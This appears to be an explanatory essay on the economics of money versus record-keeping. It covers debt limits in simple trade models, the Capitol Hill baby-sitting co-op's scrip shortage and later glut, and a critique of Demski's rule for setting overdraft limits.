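Dentler's lecture notes *Money Is Memory* (2026) work through an example. People meet at random, and in two thirds of meetings one person can make something the other wants, at a cost of 0.2 to the maker and a benefit of 1 to the other. With coins, they trade only if δ is at least 0.6. With a full record, they can agree that everyone must produce when asked and that all trade ends if anyone refuses, which works if δ is at least 0.43. At 0.7, where both systems work, average welfare is 0.89 with the record and 0.22 with coins, because people trade four times as often with the record. Much of this gap arises because each person in the model can hold at most one coin, which Dentler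 describes as a simplification and not a defect of money.

A full record can remove the need for a debt limit. Suppose Ella can see whether Frank is really busy. They can then agree to help whenever they are free and to end the arrangement, a form of exclusion, if either refuses. Walking the dog costs Frank 1 now, and the arrangement is worth half a unit per turn to him on average, so he helps as long as

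½ × δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 1,

which means that δ must be at least 2/3. No requests fail and nobody has to count. When Ella can't tell whether Frank is busy, they need a δ of 0.869 even for a limit of 1, and a third of requests fail. The limit makes up for what she can't see. A public list of past walks would not be enough to replace it, because it wouldn't show the walks that Frank could have done and didn't.

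More information can also do harm. Kocherlakota gives the example of someone with an inherited risk of heart disease. An insurer who knew all her medical purchases could infer the risk and refuse to insure her, but couldn't infer it from the money in her purse. Awaya and Fukai (2016) construct a case in which people lack some information about each other and money achieves something that memory can't, because it conveys so little about the past. Real groups usually have more information than money conveys but less than a complete record. Kocherlakota and Wallace (1996), in *Optimal Allocations With Incomplete Record-Keeping and No Commitment*, study an economy with both money and a public record that people update with a delay.

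### The baby-sitting cooperative

The best-known example of a closed currency with the wrong amount of money is a baby-sitting cooperative on Capitol Hill in Washington. Two former members, Sweeney and Sweeney, described it in 1977 in *Monetary Theory and the Great Capitol Hill Baby Sitting Co-op Crisis*. Each new family received 20 hours' worth of scrip, which it used to pay for baby-sitting, and had to return the same amount when it left. A new family therefore started with zero net wealth and a debt limit of 20 hours.

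Many families wanted a larger reserve before they spent anything, so they offered to baby-sit and stayed at home. But a family can earn scrip only when another goes out, so there was little work for anyone. Demski describes this kind of shortage in *Weird Things About Money*, with the Great Depression in mind. People want to do the work that is available, but there isn't enough money to pay them. The co-op also charged members 14 hours a year for administration and didn't spend all of it. If it kept 2 of those hours each year, a family would lose half of its original 20 hours in five years.

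The co-op first tried new rules, including one that required couples to go out at least twice a month. It eventually succeeded by giving new families 30 hours' worth of scrip and still asking for only 20 back. Within a few years there was too much scrip, and couples who wanted to go out couldn't find anyone to babysit.

The new rule kept the debt limit at 20 hours and added a gift of 10, so each family that joined and later quit left 10 hours of scrip behind. If 40 of 200 families were replaced every year, this would add 2 hours of scrip per family per year, and the rule set no limit on this growth. Issuing 30 hours and asking for 30 back would have raised the debt limit to 30 and kept scrip per family steady.

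The story fits the models well, but it is a single case told by participants, and several things changed at once. The co-op grew from about 20 families to more than 200, and its administration was taking scrip out of circulation. Some critics instead blame the fixed price of an hour's baby-sitting, since couples could otherwise have offered more scrip when baby-sitters were scarce and less when they were plentiful. The economist Zaman, who later built a formal model of the co-op, calls the Sweeneys' analysis "intuitive and heuristic". The case shows that both kinds of failure can happen in a real group of a few hundred households. It doesn't show how much scrip would have been right, or whether flexible prices would have done as well.

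### "As much as possible, but not too much"

Demski suggests allowing negative balances "as much as possible" but "not too much". In these models, more credit reduces the number of failed trades until people stop working to earn the currency. The right rule is therefore to allow as much credit as possible while people will still work, which makes "not too much" redundant.

A group that doesn't know exactly how many tokens would cause a crash should stay well below the level at which it expects one, even though the theoretical best is just short of that level. Cutting the overdraft limit from ten to five loses a pair of neighbours about 4% of their trades, but a group that issues too many tokens may lose all of its trades.

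Another reason for caution is that people may leave without settling their debts. If Frank moves away owing Ella walks, she loses them. With balances spread evenly, her average loss when he leaves is 1.4 walks if the limit is 5 and 2.6 if it is 10, including the cases in which he owes nothing. Each doubling of the limit nearly doubles this loss but saves fewer trades than the doubling before.

Demski's rule also treats the size of the overdraft as the only thing a group can change. A group whose members keep reaching the limit can forgive old debts, let prices change or find out more about who was free to help, and any of these may do more good than a larger overdraft.
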